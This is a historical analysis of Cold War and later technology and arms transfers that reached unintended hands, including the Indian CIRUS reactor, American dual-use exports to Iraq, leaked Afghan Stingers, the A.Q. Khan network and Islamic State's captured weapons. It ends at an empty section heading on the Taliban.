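President George H. W. Bush suspended military sales to China on 5 June 1989, the day after Chinese troops crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. But he allowed work on long-term projects to continue, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. That August the Pentagon was preparing to send a team to Beijing to persuade the Chinese to make a payment by 1 September and so keep the programmes from ending, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Update on China FMS Suspension* (1989). China itself gave up Peace Pearl in 1990. The National Interest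 notes that its leaders had feared depending on a foreign power that could cut them off, as Moscow had done.

American weapons therefore account for little of China's later military strength. The largest deal ended before it could modernise the fighter fleet. Around 1980, American analysts had listed weaknesses that included obsolete ships, aircraft and electronics, poor pilot training and a limited defence industry. A few hundred million dollars' worth of equipment could not have changed much of that. The F-8 was modelled on Soviet MiGs, and China mass-produced another fighter based directly on the MiG-21. Taiwan Today reported in the early 1990s that China had bought 24 Su-27s from Russia, which were far more advanced than an upgraded F-8. Russia became China's main foreign supplier of weapons, and China's own industry later took over most of the production.

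The clearest American contribution may be the Sikorsky S-70 helicopter, a version of the US Army's Black Hawk. China bought 24 of them in 1984, and the Z-20 it introduced more than thirty years later looks very similar. The effect of dual-use goods such as computers on Chinese industry is harder to measure, because China was also buying from Japan and Europe and sending students abroad.

In return, Washington got listening posts in western China that collected data on Soviet missile tests, replacing those it had lost in Iran's revolution. But arming China did not give it much influence over what China sold to others. In 1987 China was Iran's leading arms supplier, according to American intelligence officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Indicate OK of Iran Arms Ban*. It shipped about $600 million worth of weapons, including Silkworm anti-ship missiles, which threatened tankers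 that the US Navy was escorting in the Persian Gulf. China had developed the Silkworm from a Soviet missile, the P-15, rather than from American technology. Moscow had sent it P-15 prototypes in the late 1950s.

### Why skills outlasted equipment

Iran's F-14 fleet shrank because flying used up parts that Iran could not make and struggled to buy. Chinese engineers, by contrast, kept their training after the Soviet experts left and could pass it on. Soviet soldiers began training China's first missile unit in January 1958 and gave individual instruction for about three months. The Chinese then ran the training themselves, and by late July 1,357 soldiers were proficient.

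They learned on the R-2, an improved version of the German V-2 that the Soviet army had already retired. Its age limited its value in a war, but it was still almost as useful for teaching. Qian Xuesen, the head of China's missile academy, told the soldiers that it was a teaching tool that "enables us to avoid detours". Moscow may have helped China's missile programme more by sending old equipment with good instructors than it would have by selling its best missiles without instructors.

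China's hydrogen bomb shows how far a recipient can go beyond what its supplier was willing to share. Soviet advisers gave the Chinese no satisfactory answers about how such a weapon worked. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) recounts that Chinese physicists began with an incomplete Soviet design, the layer cake, which alternated layers of atomic bomb material and fusion fuel. After about a year they concluded it could not lead to a true hydrogen bomb. They searched decades of foreign newspapers and found only a sentence praising an unexplained "brilliant idea" by the American physicist Edward Teller. They worked out the principle themselves and tested it in December 1966, two years and two months after China's first atomic explosion. None of the other four early nuclear powers made this step so quickly.

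The Soviet Union deserves only part of the credit for this. It had helped build the laboratories and trained many of the staff. But Peng Huanwu, who led the hydrogen bomb research from 1963, had studied under the physicist Max Born in Britain, and Qian Xuesen had trained in the United States. Ichikawa suggests that Soviet scientists, cut off from Western research by the Cold War, were eager to learn from Chinese colleagues who had studied in the West.

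Iran also kept some of what Americans had taught it. F-14 pilots whom the new government had purged came back to train new crews. Engineers copied some components and adapted the American Hawk, a ground-launched missile, so that fighters could fire it. In Nadimi's view, this drive for self-sufficiency also spurred Iran's ballistic missile and drone programmes. But knowing how to fly and repair an F-14 did not enable Iran to manufacture one. China needed the work of hundreds of factories to turn its physicists' knowledge into a bomb.

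The difference determines how much a supplier can achieve by changing its mind later. When the United States retired its own F-14s in 2006, it had them torn apart by machine instead of storing them in the desert, so that no parts could reach Iran. Withholding parts still mattered 27 years after the revolution. Moscow had no comparable option in China. A secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing later called the decision to withhold the model bomb a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese project and left the Soviet Union without any leverage.

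## Civilian supplies turned into weapons: India and Iraq

India and Iraq turned civilian supplies to military use while they were still on good terms with their suppliers, whereas China and Iran became their suppliers' opponents before the technology did much harm. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion in a Canadian research reactor. Iraq made poison gas in plants it had ordered as pesticide factories. Such conversion is hard to prevent because the goods have a civilian use, so the supplier has to judge what the buyer intends as well as what the goods can do.

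### India's reactor and the promise of peaceful use

Canada offered India a nuclear reactor in 1955 under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme Commonwealth governments had created partly to keep newly independent Asian countries from turning to communism. The United States supplied about 21 tons of heavy water, which let the reactor run on natural uranium, so India did not have to import enriched fuel. The reactor, called CIRUS after Canada, India and the United States, started up near Bombay in 1960 and could make roughly enough plutonium for one bomb a year.

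India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. Neither agreement defined "peaceful" or mentioned explosives, and neither gave inspectors a right to check. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not yet exist when the governments signed in 1956.

India then built its own plant to separate the plutonium. Its engineers, some of whom had trained at American laboratories, used methods that the United States had declassified.

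Both suppliers noticed the gap in the agreements before India used it. In 1970 the United States told India that it would regard an explosion using plutonium from the reactor as a breach of the heavy water contract. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, sent a similar warning the next year. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, replied that there was no need to interpret the agreement for a hypothetical case. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

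The phrase sounded more plausible then than it does now, because both superpowers had experimented with nuclear explosions for excavation and mining. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India refused to sign, promised its members a share of any benefits from such explosions. But a nuclear device built for excavation could also destroy a city. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led India's project, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

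How much time CIRUS saved India depends on who else would have sold it a reactor. Britain and France were also bidding for Indian business, so a Canadian refusal might have delayed India by only a year or two. Without any imported reactor of this kind, India would have waited much longer. Dhruva, India's own large research reactor, did not start up until 1985. Indian engineers would presumably have begun Dhruva sooner without CIRUS, but they would have lacked the experience they gained from running it.

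### Whose adversary was India?

Although India was an enemy of neither supplier, its relations with the United States were strained. India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in August 1971. That December, during India's war with Pakistan, President Nixon sent an aircraft carrier group into the Bay of Bengal to show support for Pakistan.

Pakistan, a US ally, had more to fear from an Indian bomb. It had lost its eastern half, now Bangladesh, in the 1971 war with India. Its leaders decided to seek a bomb in 1972, and India's 1974 test made the effort more urgent. The centrifuge designs Pakistan acquired for this effort later reached Iran, so CIRUS did some harm to the United States and Canada, though indirectly, through Pakistan's response. India's main reason for wanting the option of a bomb was China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested its own bomb in 1964.

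The Indian case therefore counts as blowback only if blowback includes harm to an ally. It is still good evidence about how civilian supplies are turned into weapons, because India, a friendly democracy, openly used a civilian reactor for a purpose its suppliers had told it they would not accept.

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days. The test also led seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union and France, to begin meeting in London in 1975 as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Because the group was separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it could include France, a major seller that had not signed the treaty. The members agreed to restrain exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants and to require buyers to explicitly rule out using what they bought for any nuclear explosive device. This requirement removed the ambiguity that India had relied on. In 2008,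 the group exempted India from its rule against supplying countries that do not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. The United States, which by then wanted India as a partner against China, had urged the exemption.

### Why Washington opened trade with Iraq

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, but by early 1982 Iranian forces were winning back territory. The Reagan administration, which had inherited hostility with Iran from the hostage crisis, did not want Iran to win. In February 1982 it took Iraq off the list of state sponsors of terrorism. *U.S. Diplomatic and Commercial Relationships with Iraq, 1980* (Hurd and Rangwala, 2000), a chronology compiled from press reports, histories and congressional records, reports that it did so despite intelligence that Iraq still supported terrorist groups. The United States and Iraq restored full diplomatic relations in November 1984,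 eight months after the State Department had publicly concluded that Iraq was using chemical weapons. In 1985 the House of Representatives passed a bill to put Iraq back on the list, but the bill's sponsor dropped it after Secretary of State George Shultz gave an assurance that Iraq had distanced itself from terrorism.

The delisting allowed Iraq to buy American aircraft, helicopters and controlled dual-use goods even for military users, according to *U.S. Military Items Exported or Transferred to Iraq in the 1980s* (1994), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The State Department still refused to license weapons for either side in the war, except for items to protect Iraq's head of state. Most of the $48 million it approved under that exception was for communications devices that never left the United States.

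The Commerce Department, however, approved 771 licences to export dual-use goods to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, worth $1.5 billion, and rejected only 39 applications. Commerce officials told the GAO that they could not legally refuse goods controlled on national security grounds unless they believed Iraq would pass them on to a controlled country, usually a member of the Soviet bloc. Rules aimed at the Soviet Union therefore allowed sales to Iraq, which American troops fought in 1991.

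Rivalry with Iran explains why this trade began better than it explains why it later grew. The war ended in August 1988. According to Hurd and Rangwala, Commerce granted 65 licences from September to December that year, at more than double the monthly rate of the preceding eight months. In October 1989 President George H. W. Bush signed a directive proposing economic and political incentives to moderate Iraq's behaviour and increase American influence there. American exporters also wanted Iraq's business.

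### What the $1.5 billion bought

The United States approved licences to export $1.5 billion of sensitive technology to Iraq, and writers often cite this figure as the value of what it sold. More than $1 billion of it was for heavy trucks, under three licences. The Commerce Department told the GAO that none of these trucks reached Iraq, because the buyers withdrew at the last minute. That leaves less than $500 million, of which $308 million was for aircraft, helicopters and parts. Exporters may have left other licences unused too, so Iraq may have received less than the remaining total under these approvals.

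*Licensing Mass Destruction*, completed in 1991 by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks weapons proliferation, also opens with the $1.5 billion figure. But it puts Iraq's purchases of American computers at $96 million, or a quarter of Iraq's dual-use imports from the United States, which implies a total of about $385 million. The group attributes $567 million in approvals to Iraq's Ministry of Defence, yet the items it lists for the ministry total less than $4 million. The undelivered trucks probably account for much of the difference.

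The GAO and the Wisconsin Project used the same licensing data for different purposes. The GAO mostly explained what the rules had allowed, drawing on interviews with officials at Commerce, State and Defense and on State Department cables going back to 1982. The Wisconsin Project took the list of licences that Commerce released in March 1991 and compared the Iraqi buyers with organisations known to work on weapons. It identified sixteen such buyers, all of which had bought American computers, worth about $25 million in total.

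It also disputed the idea that Commerce could not have refused. The department's criteria required it to consider whether the stated use was acceptable and whether the buyer's country was trying to build nuclear weapons or missiles. Separate rules required it to consult the Energy Department about goods useful for nuclear weapons, and the project listed 20 computer sales that Commerce had approved without doing so. Commerce officials were right that the controls written against the Soviet bloc did not cover Iraq, but other controls did.

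Some of the warnings were specific. In November 1986 the Pentagon wrote to Commerce that a large site called Sa'ad 16 was working on missiles. There were eight computer sales to the organisation building the site, and Commerce approved seven of them after that date. The State Department saw such warnings differently, complaining in an April 1986 memo that the Pentagon had found a way to block "legitimate high-tech sales to Iraq".

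The Wisconsin Project's method is good at identifying dangerous buyers, but it cannot show what a buyer did with the goods. In early 1988 Commerce licensed machine tools and other equipment for Nassr, a state enterprise, after the application had listed "rocketcases" as one use. The project suggested in 1991 that this equipment may have helped build the Scud missile that killed American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. UN inspectors later found a welding machine from the same transaction on a centrifuge production line at a nuclear weapons plant. The project was right that Nassr was a dangerous buyer, but at least part of the equipment had gone to a different weapons programme from the one it had suggested.

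Other licences on the list went to the University of Baghdad, the Ministry of Irrigation and the post and telephone service, which bought a computer system for $3.6 million. The project argued that the Iraqi military could have used any sensitive import, but that is not evidence that it did.

In *Testimony* to the Senate Banking Committee, Gary Milhollin (1992), who directed the Wisconsin Project, distinguished more carefully between the American goods that UN inspectors had found in Iraq's weapons programmes and those that Commerce had licensed but nobody had yet found. In the nuclear programme, the inspectors had found the welding machine, two instruments for measuring the quality of enriched uranium, and pump oil. Commerce had licensed all of these. At chemical weapons sites, they had found American compressors, regulators, motors and a system for filling shells. But the UN said that it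 had not determined how these items reached Iraq, and that their makers might not have known.

Senator Donald Riegle, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, did not keep this distinction. In the committee's hearing record, *United States Dual-Use Exports to Iraq* (1994), he recalled that inspectors had identified many American items exported under Commerce licences and used in Iraq's chemical, nuclear and missile programmes. His account agrees with Milhollin's list on the nuclear programme but goes further than the UN had on the chemical programme.

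The committee's main report that year, usually called the Riegle report, examined whether chemical or biological agents had made American veterans of the 1991 war ill. Riegle's staff interviewed more than 600 of them. The Senate Banking Committee's *U.S. Exports of Biological Materials to Iraq* describes how the staff traced biological exports by asking Commerce for its licensing information and then contacting a principal supplier. The supplier's own records from 1985 onward showed shipments of disease-causing organisms to Iraq. Shipping records are better evidence than licences because they show what was sent. They do not show what Iraq did with each sample, but UN inspectors later confirmed that its biological weapons programme had used bacterial strains from foreign suppliers.

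Helicopters are the most disputed case of American goods turned to military use. Iraq promised not to use them for military purposes when it bought them, and in 1985 a European company sold Iraq kits for arming them. The GAO could not establish whether Iraq fitted the kits. Hurd and Rangwala cite a 1991 newspaper account in which American intelligence reported that Iraq had used American helicopters to spray Kurds with chemicals in 1988. If that is correct, Iraq did not need the kits to turn the helicopters to military use.

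### Who supplied the chemical weapons programme

Iraq began large-scale work on chemical weapons in 1981 but could not make the necessary equipment or most of the ingredients. It set up the State Establishment for Pesticide Production to attract the foreign contractors it needed. The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) explains that this cover was convincing because pesticide plants used similar equipment and raw materials, and Iraqi farmers did need pesticides.

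UN inspectors learned a great deal about the suppliers but published few names. *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), by UNMOVIC, the UN commission then responsible for inspecting Iraq, counts more than 200 foreign suppliers of important items for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. About 95 percent of the ingredients for chemical agents came from abroad, and foreign contractors designed most of the plants, though not as weapons plants. A later UNMOVIC compendium, *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, deliberately leaves out the names of countries and companies. Governments had given the inspectors their most sensitive information only once they were satisfied it would stay confidential, and some never cooperated fully.

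The Duelfer report (CIA, 2004) sets out the findings of the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The team found that West German businesses, using East German designs, had supervised construction of Iraq's main chemical weapons production site, near Samarra. One of them, Karl Kolb, described what it built as "general multi-purpose pilot plants", which the CIA thought allowed the firm to deny any part in a weapons programme. Iraq also bought ordinary bombs from Spain and modified them to carry chemicals.

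*The Means to Make the Poisons Came From the West* (Milhollin, 2003) uses data Iraq gave inspectors about its chemical imports. In the data, German and French firms sold far more of the specialised equipment than anyone else, and no American firm appears. Iraq usually admitted a purchase only when it knew inspectors had already found out, so the list is incomplete, but the purchases on it probably took place. Milhollin assigned each item to the exporter's country, not the manufacturer's. This could explain why inspectors found American-made compressors at a site with no declared American suppliers, since a European dealer may have sold them.

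At least one American company illegally supplied the chemical programme. Alcolac, of Baltimore, exported a chemical that can be used to make mustard gas, and the Justice Department successfully prosecuted the company. In GulfLINK's *Questions from Chairman Riegle*, the Defense Intelligence Agency says its analysts helped with the investigation. The agency was much less involved with legal exports, because Commerce sent the Pentagon only 16 dual-use cases to review between 1980 and 1994, and only two of these reached the agency. It recommended refusing both.

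Hurd and Rangwala cite a broader count from a 1990 study, which lists 207 firms from 21 countries that contributed to Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear or missile programmes. Eighty-six were West German, 18 British, 18 American (about 9 percent), 17 Austrian and 16 French. Counting firms is a crude measure, since a company that sold one computer counts as much as one that built a factory, but a better measure for chemical weapons would probably lower the American share.

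The US Commerce Department licensed both the Hewlett Packard equipment that Iraq bought for a radar factory and the DuPont pump oil that turned up in its nuclear programme. The sales were unwise but legal, and neither product was for chemical weapons. Yet the American news programme Democracy Now! (2002), relaying a German newspaper, reported that at least 24 US corporations, including Hewlett Packard and DuPont, had "illegally" helped Iraq build biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The newspaper also counted as many as 80 German companies that had helped.

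UNMOVIC found that some suppliers knew the final use of what they sold, but many did not. One foreign company, which UNMOVIC does not name, provided 6,500 rockets with warheads specifically designed to hold the nerve agent sarin. A former inspector told Milhollin about an order for chemicals whose purpose should have been obvious to anyone who read the whole list.

Chemical weapons did most of their harm outside the supplier countries. Iraq told inspectors it had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions by 1988, against Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population. It did not use them against the American-led coalition in 1991. According to the CIA, Saddam Hussein believed the weapons had helped deter the coalition from advancing on Baghdad. However, the coalition's UN mandate was to free Kuwait, and its leaders had other reasons to stop there.

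West Germany's contribution was large, but it fits the definition of blowback less well because the firms were selling for money, and there is little sign that they or their government were trying to gain ground on a rival. The United States was motivated by rivalry, but its licensed exports helped Iraq's nuclear and missile work more than its chemical weapons, and Iraq had not built a nuclear bomb when the war began in 1991. Milhollin told the Senate that West Germany had contributed more important parts of Iraq's arsenal than Americans had.

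### The Australia Group

In March 1984 a UN mission confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war. Several governments responded by requiring export licences for certain chemicals, but their lists differed, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia proposed that they coordinate, and 15 countries met in Brussels in June 1985. The group they formed, now called the Australia Group, is an informal arrangement with no treaty. Members agree on common lists of goods, and each government decides on its own exports. Later in the 1980s they added equipment for making chemical and biological agents to the lists.

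Iraq acknowledged to inspectors that these controls, together with similar ones on missiles, had significantly affected its programmes. It ran short of chemicals and equipment. According to UNMOVIC, it adapted by moving its orders to countries without controls, stockpiling more than it needed, and buying through chains of brokers who supplied false certificates about the final user. It obtained more than 1,000 tons of chemical ingredients in this way. Each extra broker and bank account raised the price, which mattered less to a government with oil revenue than it would have to a poorer one.

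Iraq also began building plants to make its own chemical weapons ingredients. An American intelligence assessment, *Iraq's Chemical Warfare Program* (1990), forecast that by 1993 these plants would supply nearly everything Iraq needed, so embargoes on most of these chemicals would no longer be a concern for it. The 1991 war destroyed much of the programme before then, so nobody knows whether the forecast was right.

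The controls' late start was a bigger weakness than smuggling. Iraq reported using almost two-thirds of its chemical weapons in the last 18 months of the war, starting in early 1987, well over a year after the Australia Group was formed. Foreign firms had built the main production site between 1982 and 1984, and the new licences applied only to future sales.

The biological programme started later and ran into export controls at an earlier stage of its development. Iraq tried and failed to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated weapons plant. It then took equipment from civilian facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate purposes, and made biological agents in a factory that a foreign contractor had built to produce foot-and-mouth vaccine.

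## Weapons and designs that reached third parties: Afghanistan, Pakistan and Iraq

Technology can reach an adversary even if the recipient stays on the supplier's side, because the recipient may sell, share or lose it. Iran had American Stinger missiles by 1987, while the Afghan fighters Washington had meant them for were still fighting the Soviet Union. The same year, a Pakistani network sold Iran centrifuge designs, although Pakistan was then an American partner. Islamic State and the Taliban later captured weapons the United States had supplied to forces fighting them.

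### The decision to send Stingers

After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the CIA armed the Afghan resistance, known as the mujahideen. For six years it mostly gave them Soviet- and Chinese-made weapons, so that Washington could deny its involvement. These included the SA-7, a shoulder-fired missile that homes in on the heat of aircraft engines. Its electronics often failed, and Soviet helicopters could divert it with flares. The American Stinger, a more advanced missile of the same kind, weighed about 35 pounds, could attack an aircraft from any direction and was much harder to divert.

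In March 1986 the Reagan administration approved several hundred Stingers for the mujahideen and for Angolan rebels, who were also fighting a Soviet-backed government. *U.S. Sends New Arms To Rebels* (Ottaway and Tyler, 1986) described the dispute behind the decision. Supporters in the Pentagon, the CIA and the Senate wanted to protect the rebels from Soviet gunships, which had inflicted heavy casualties over the previous year. Opponents in the State Department and the CIA argued that American-made weapons could turn local wars into confrontations with Moscow.

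Some critics also foresaw blowback. Senator Dennis DeConcini warned that an anti-American guerrilla with a Stinger could turn a US aircraft "into a bright orange inferno", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in '80s*. Intelligence officials were more worried that the Soviet Union would learn how the missile worked. *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (Kunkle, 2023), which draws heavily on a 1999 study by the political scientist Alan Kuperman, found that this concern came too late, because by 1985 Moscow had access to the design through a leaked defence memorandum between the United States and three NATO allies. Soviet special forces captured four Stingers near Kandahar in early 1987, but probably learned less from them than the CIA had feared.

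### How the missiles leaked

The CIA left distribution entirely to Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI). Washington agreed to supply 250 launchers and 1,000 to 1,200 missiles a year. Pakistan did not want Americans overseeing training in the region, so ISI officers trained in the United States and then taught the Afghans in three-week courses of about 20 people. The CIA therefore had little direct knowledge of who received the missiles.

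Kunkle reports that the ISI kept as many as 200 Stinger missiles. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Pakistan also gave some to China. Afghan commanders hoarded others, partly as status symbols and partly to fight the Afghan government after the Soviets left. By August 1987, the ISI counted only 187 fired. The CIA loosened its restrictions anyway, and an American intelligence source later recalled "handing them out like lollipops."

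Iran obtained its Stingers in 1987, but accounts differ on how. Yunis Khalis, an Afghan resistance leader, said that a five-truck convoy had strayed across the border in late May and that Iranian guards had seized nine missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). Pakistani intelligence officials put the number at sixteen. Other reports said that two Afghan commanders had sold missiles to Iran for $1 million. Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, thought the seizure plausible, but the Pentagon's investigation was inconclusive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran May Have 'Requisitioned' Afghan Stingers, Weinberger Says*. The difference matters because better training might have kept a convoy from getting lost but would not have prevented a sale.

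Estimates of how many missiles Washington supplied range from "hundreds", in GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004), to about 2,000, the figure analysts discussed with the broadcaster RFE/RL. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the agreed annual supply. In the 1990s the CIA set aside $65 million to buy missiles back. The US government offered as much as $100,000 each, and at that price the budget would have bought 650. Some commanders sold, but many did not, and by the late 1990s an estimated 300 to 600 Stingers were still missing. In 2001 American intelligence believed that the Taliban, the Islamist movement that then ruled most of Afghanistan, had about 100. After the American invasion that autumn, a source involved in further purchases told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that US forces had recovered 26 and that more than 200 were still missing.

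### Feared attacks and recorded ones

People worried most about attacks on American military aircraft and on airliners. The clearest evidence of a threat to American forces comes from the Persian Gulf, where US helicopters fought Iranian patrol boats on 8 October 1987. Americans found Stinger batteries and other equipment on the boats, but no missiles or launchers. Iran certainly had Stingers, but it is uncertain whether it used them. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Claims to Be Building Its Own Stinger Missiles* reported an Iranian news agency's claim that the crews had fired Stingers at the helicopters, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The CIA's leaking pipeline* presented this as fact. But according to Iran Times' *Pak general says Iran stole Stinger missiles*, nobody is believed to have fired one at an American aircraft.

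In 2001 the Taliban's Stingers seemed about to become a serious danger, because American special forces would have to fly low over Afghan valleys to find Osama bin Laden. US officials tested some of the missiles they had bought back and found that they still worked. Analysts told RFE/RL that most of the others were probably too old to use, and no wave of Stinger attacks followed.

The best figures on attacks against airliners cover shoulder-fired missiles of every make. The State Department estimated in 2003 that these missiles had hit more than 40 aircraft since the 1970s, causing at least 24 crashes and more than 600 deaths. The count presumably excludes military aircraft, since the mujahideen alone hit more than 40 of those. The only attack outside a conflict area was in November 2002, when terrorists fired at an airliner in Mombasa, Kenya, and missed.

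The missing Stingers were also a small part of the supply available to terrorists. After the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, looters emptied Iraqi depots that held thousands of Soviet-designed shoulder-fired missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iraq's Looted Arms Depots* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency believed about 4,000 were still missing in November 2004, and that the agency tripled its estimate of black-market missiles worldwide to 6,000. Even if 600 Stingers were still missing, they would have been only a tenth of that total.

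The recorded attacks were few and did far less harm than critics predicted in 1986, but that doesn't prove the risk was small when Washington took it. The buyback removed some missiles, age disabled others, and the Stinger was difficult to fire without training.

### How much the Stinger achieved

Whether the leaks were worth accepting depends on how much the Stinger missile harmed the Soviet Union. Many Americans believed the missile had won the war. Congressman Charlie Wilson, who had championed aid to the mujahideen, said in 1989 that the Stinger had made Soviet helicopters "useless", according to The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015).

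The Stinger changed how Soviet pilots flew. The mujahideen first used it on 25 September 1986, when they reportedly fired five missiles and destroyed three helicopters. Jets began flying higher, which made their bombing less accurate, and helicopter crews avoided risky missions or left them to the Afghan government's air force. The number of aircraft the missile destroyed is less certain. The ISI counted about 140 hits from the 187 missiles fired by August 1987, but it wanted the supply to continue and so had a reason to overstate the total. Kunkle estimates elsewhere that each missile had about a 20 percent chance of bringing down an aircraft, which would mean fewer than 40 losses from those 187 missiles. By then the Soviets were developing better flares and devices that dispersed engine heat, and in 1988 they lost fewer than 50 aircraft to all causes.

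The evidence that the Stinger drove the Soviet Union out is much weaker. *Afghanistan and the End of the Cold War* points out that Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev intensified the search for a settlement more than 18 months before the missile arrived. In October 1985 he read aloud to the Politburo letters from Soviet citizens about the dead and wounded, according to Lawfare, which attributes the withdrawal mainly to domestic concerns. In November 1986, only two months after the first Stinger attack, the Politburo set a two-year deadline for leaving, and nobody at the meeting mentioned the missile. The Stinger may have made it harder for Soviet generals to argue for staying longer, but it probably did not cause the decision to leave.

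Kunkle also argues that Washington sent more missiles than it needed. Soviet pilots could not tell a Stinger from an SA-7 in flight, so after the first losses they had to treat every missile as a Stinger. If so, a few hundred missiles might have produced most of the pilots' caution, while later shipments mainly added to the number that went missing.

### Pakistan's bomb and the price of a partner

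The United States needed Pakistan to get weapons to the mujahideen, so it was reluctant to punish Pakistan for building a nuclear bomb. The bomb's central technology came from Europe, not the United States. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, an enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. In 1975 he took home Urenco's centrifuge designs and his knowledge of its suppliers, and Pakistan then bought components from European firms. Khan stole the designs, so Urenco's loss is not blowback from sharing. The firms chose to sell the components, but mainly for profit rather than to win a rivalry.

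President Jimmy Carter pressed Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, to give up the nuclear programme, without success. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan his administration eased the pressure, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). In July 1982 Ronald Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's secret nuclear purchasing, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. That December Reagan told Zia not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or reprocess fuel without them. The National Security Archive found that American officials concluded Zia had lied about the programme, but that this conclusion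 conflicted with their priority in Afghanistan.

Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* quotes an American document that described "a stark choice". If Washington accepted Pakistan's nuclear program, Congress would almost certainly cut off aid, India might attack Pakistan's nuclear sites, and American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons would lose credibility. But ending the security relationship with Pakistan would endanger the Afghan resistance.

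In practice, Washington protected its relationship with Pakistan. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) describes officials debating whether to enforce Reagan's limits. An official at the US arms control agency said the State Department may have influenced the trial of a Pakistani nuclear smuggler for fear of upsetting Pakistan. Reagan also exempted Pakistan from a law requiring sanctions, according to Dawn. The United States banned aid in 1990, soon after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. Even then, officials read the 1985 law as covering only sales between governments, so Pakistan could still buy American arms from commercial firms.

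Khan meanwhile sold what he had brought from Europe. His network supplied Iran with centrifuge drawings and sample parts in 1987 and with more equipment in the 1990s. From 1997 it supplied Libya with centrifuges, and later with a Chinese bomb design. It also supplied North Korea with centrifuges. Governments and investigators uncovered the network between 2002 and 2004. In 2010 North Korea revealed an enrichment plant, which raised further questions about what Khan had provided, according to the National Security Archive.

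The United States gave Pakistan money, weapons and diplomatic protection. It did not license the centrifuge exports, so it could only have penalised Pakistan or pressured the European governments. Aid may have helped the bomb programme indirectly, by paying for things that Pakistan would otherwise have had to buy itself. Any such help was a side effect of keeping Pakistan as a partner against the Soviet Union, and is a weaker case of blowback than the Stingers, which Washington supplied.

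It is uncertain what tougher American treatment of Pakistan would have achieved. *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* argues that Pakistan may have been a covert nuclear power since as early as 1979, which would mean it had the essentials before American tolerance began. Ending aid in 1990 did not stop Pakistan from testing a bomb in 1998 or Khan from supplying Libya. An earlier cut-off might have slowed the programme and perhaps delayed the first sale to Iran, but Washington would have risked losing its supply route to the mujahideen.

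### Islamic State's weapons

After Islamic State captured American equipment from the Iraqi army in 2014, its propaganda often displayed American rifles. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017) tested whether these rifles were typical of the group's weapons by examining what its opponents had recovered from it. Between July 2014 and November 2017, investigators made 111 site visits in Iraq and Syria. They photographed 1,832 weapons and 40,984 pieces of ammunition and recorded their serial and lot numbers. For selected items, they then asked manufacturers and governments to identify the buyers.

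Only 2 percent of the weapons were American-made. Russia and China together had made more than half of the weapons and ammunition, and most of the rest came from eastern Europe. The sample is large but not random. The investigators could not reach most of Syria, and Iraqi or Kurdish soldiers, who prized American rifles, may have kept captured ones before anyone could record them. The 2 percent also excludes vehicles, so it is consistent with the large captures of 2014.

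Counts of American-made weapons also leave out those that the United States bought elsewhere. Washington armed Syrian rebels fighting a government that Russia and Iran supported, and it equipped some groups to fight Islamic State. It often supplied them with Soviet-type weapons bought from Bulgaria and Romania. In most of the traced cases, it had promised the sellers not to pass the weapons on without consent. Conflict Armament Research documented twelve cases in which arms sold to the US Army or American companies ended up with Islamic State. In the fastest case, Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the US Army on 12 December 2015, and Iraqi police recovered its launch tube in Ramadi 59 days later.

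In December 2014 Romania delivered 9,252 anti-tank rockets to the US Army. In June 2016 Islamic State defeated the New Syrian Army, a rebel group that the United States had armed and trained. Islamic State released a video of the captured weapons, in which a crate had the same lot number as the Romanian rockets. Investigators found rockets from that lot near Fallujah, in Tal Afar and in Mosul.

The investigators traced only selected items, so no figure is available for the overall share of weapons that the United States supplied. According to 42 of the 67 replies they received about weapons, the original buyer was the Iraqi government. At least 12 percent of the sample came from Iraqi stocks, but some of those predated the American invasion, and the United States had paid for only part of the rest.

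Islamic State could have found assault rifles in Iraq and Syria without American help. Modern anti-tank weapons were scarcer, so a few of them may have mattered more than many rifles. Conflict Armament Research concluded that foreign supplies to Syrian factions, including large Saudi purchases, had given Islamic State more and better weapons than it could have captured on the battlefield alone. It acknowledged that the anti-tank weapons' effect was hard to measure.

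### What the Taliban inherited

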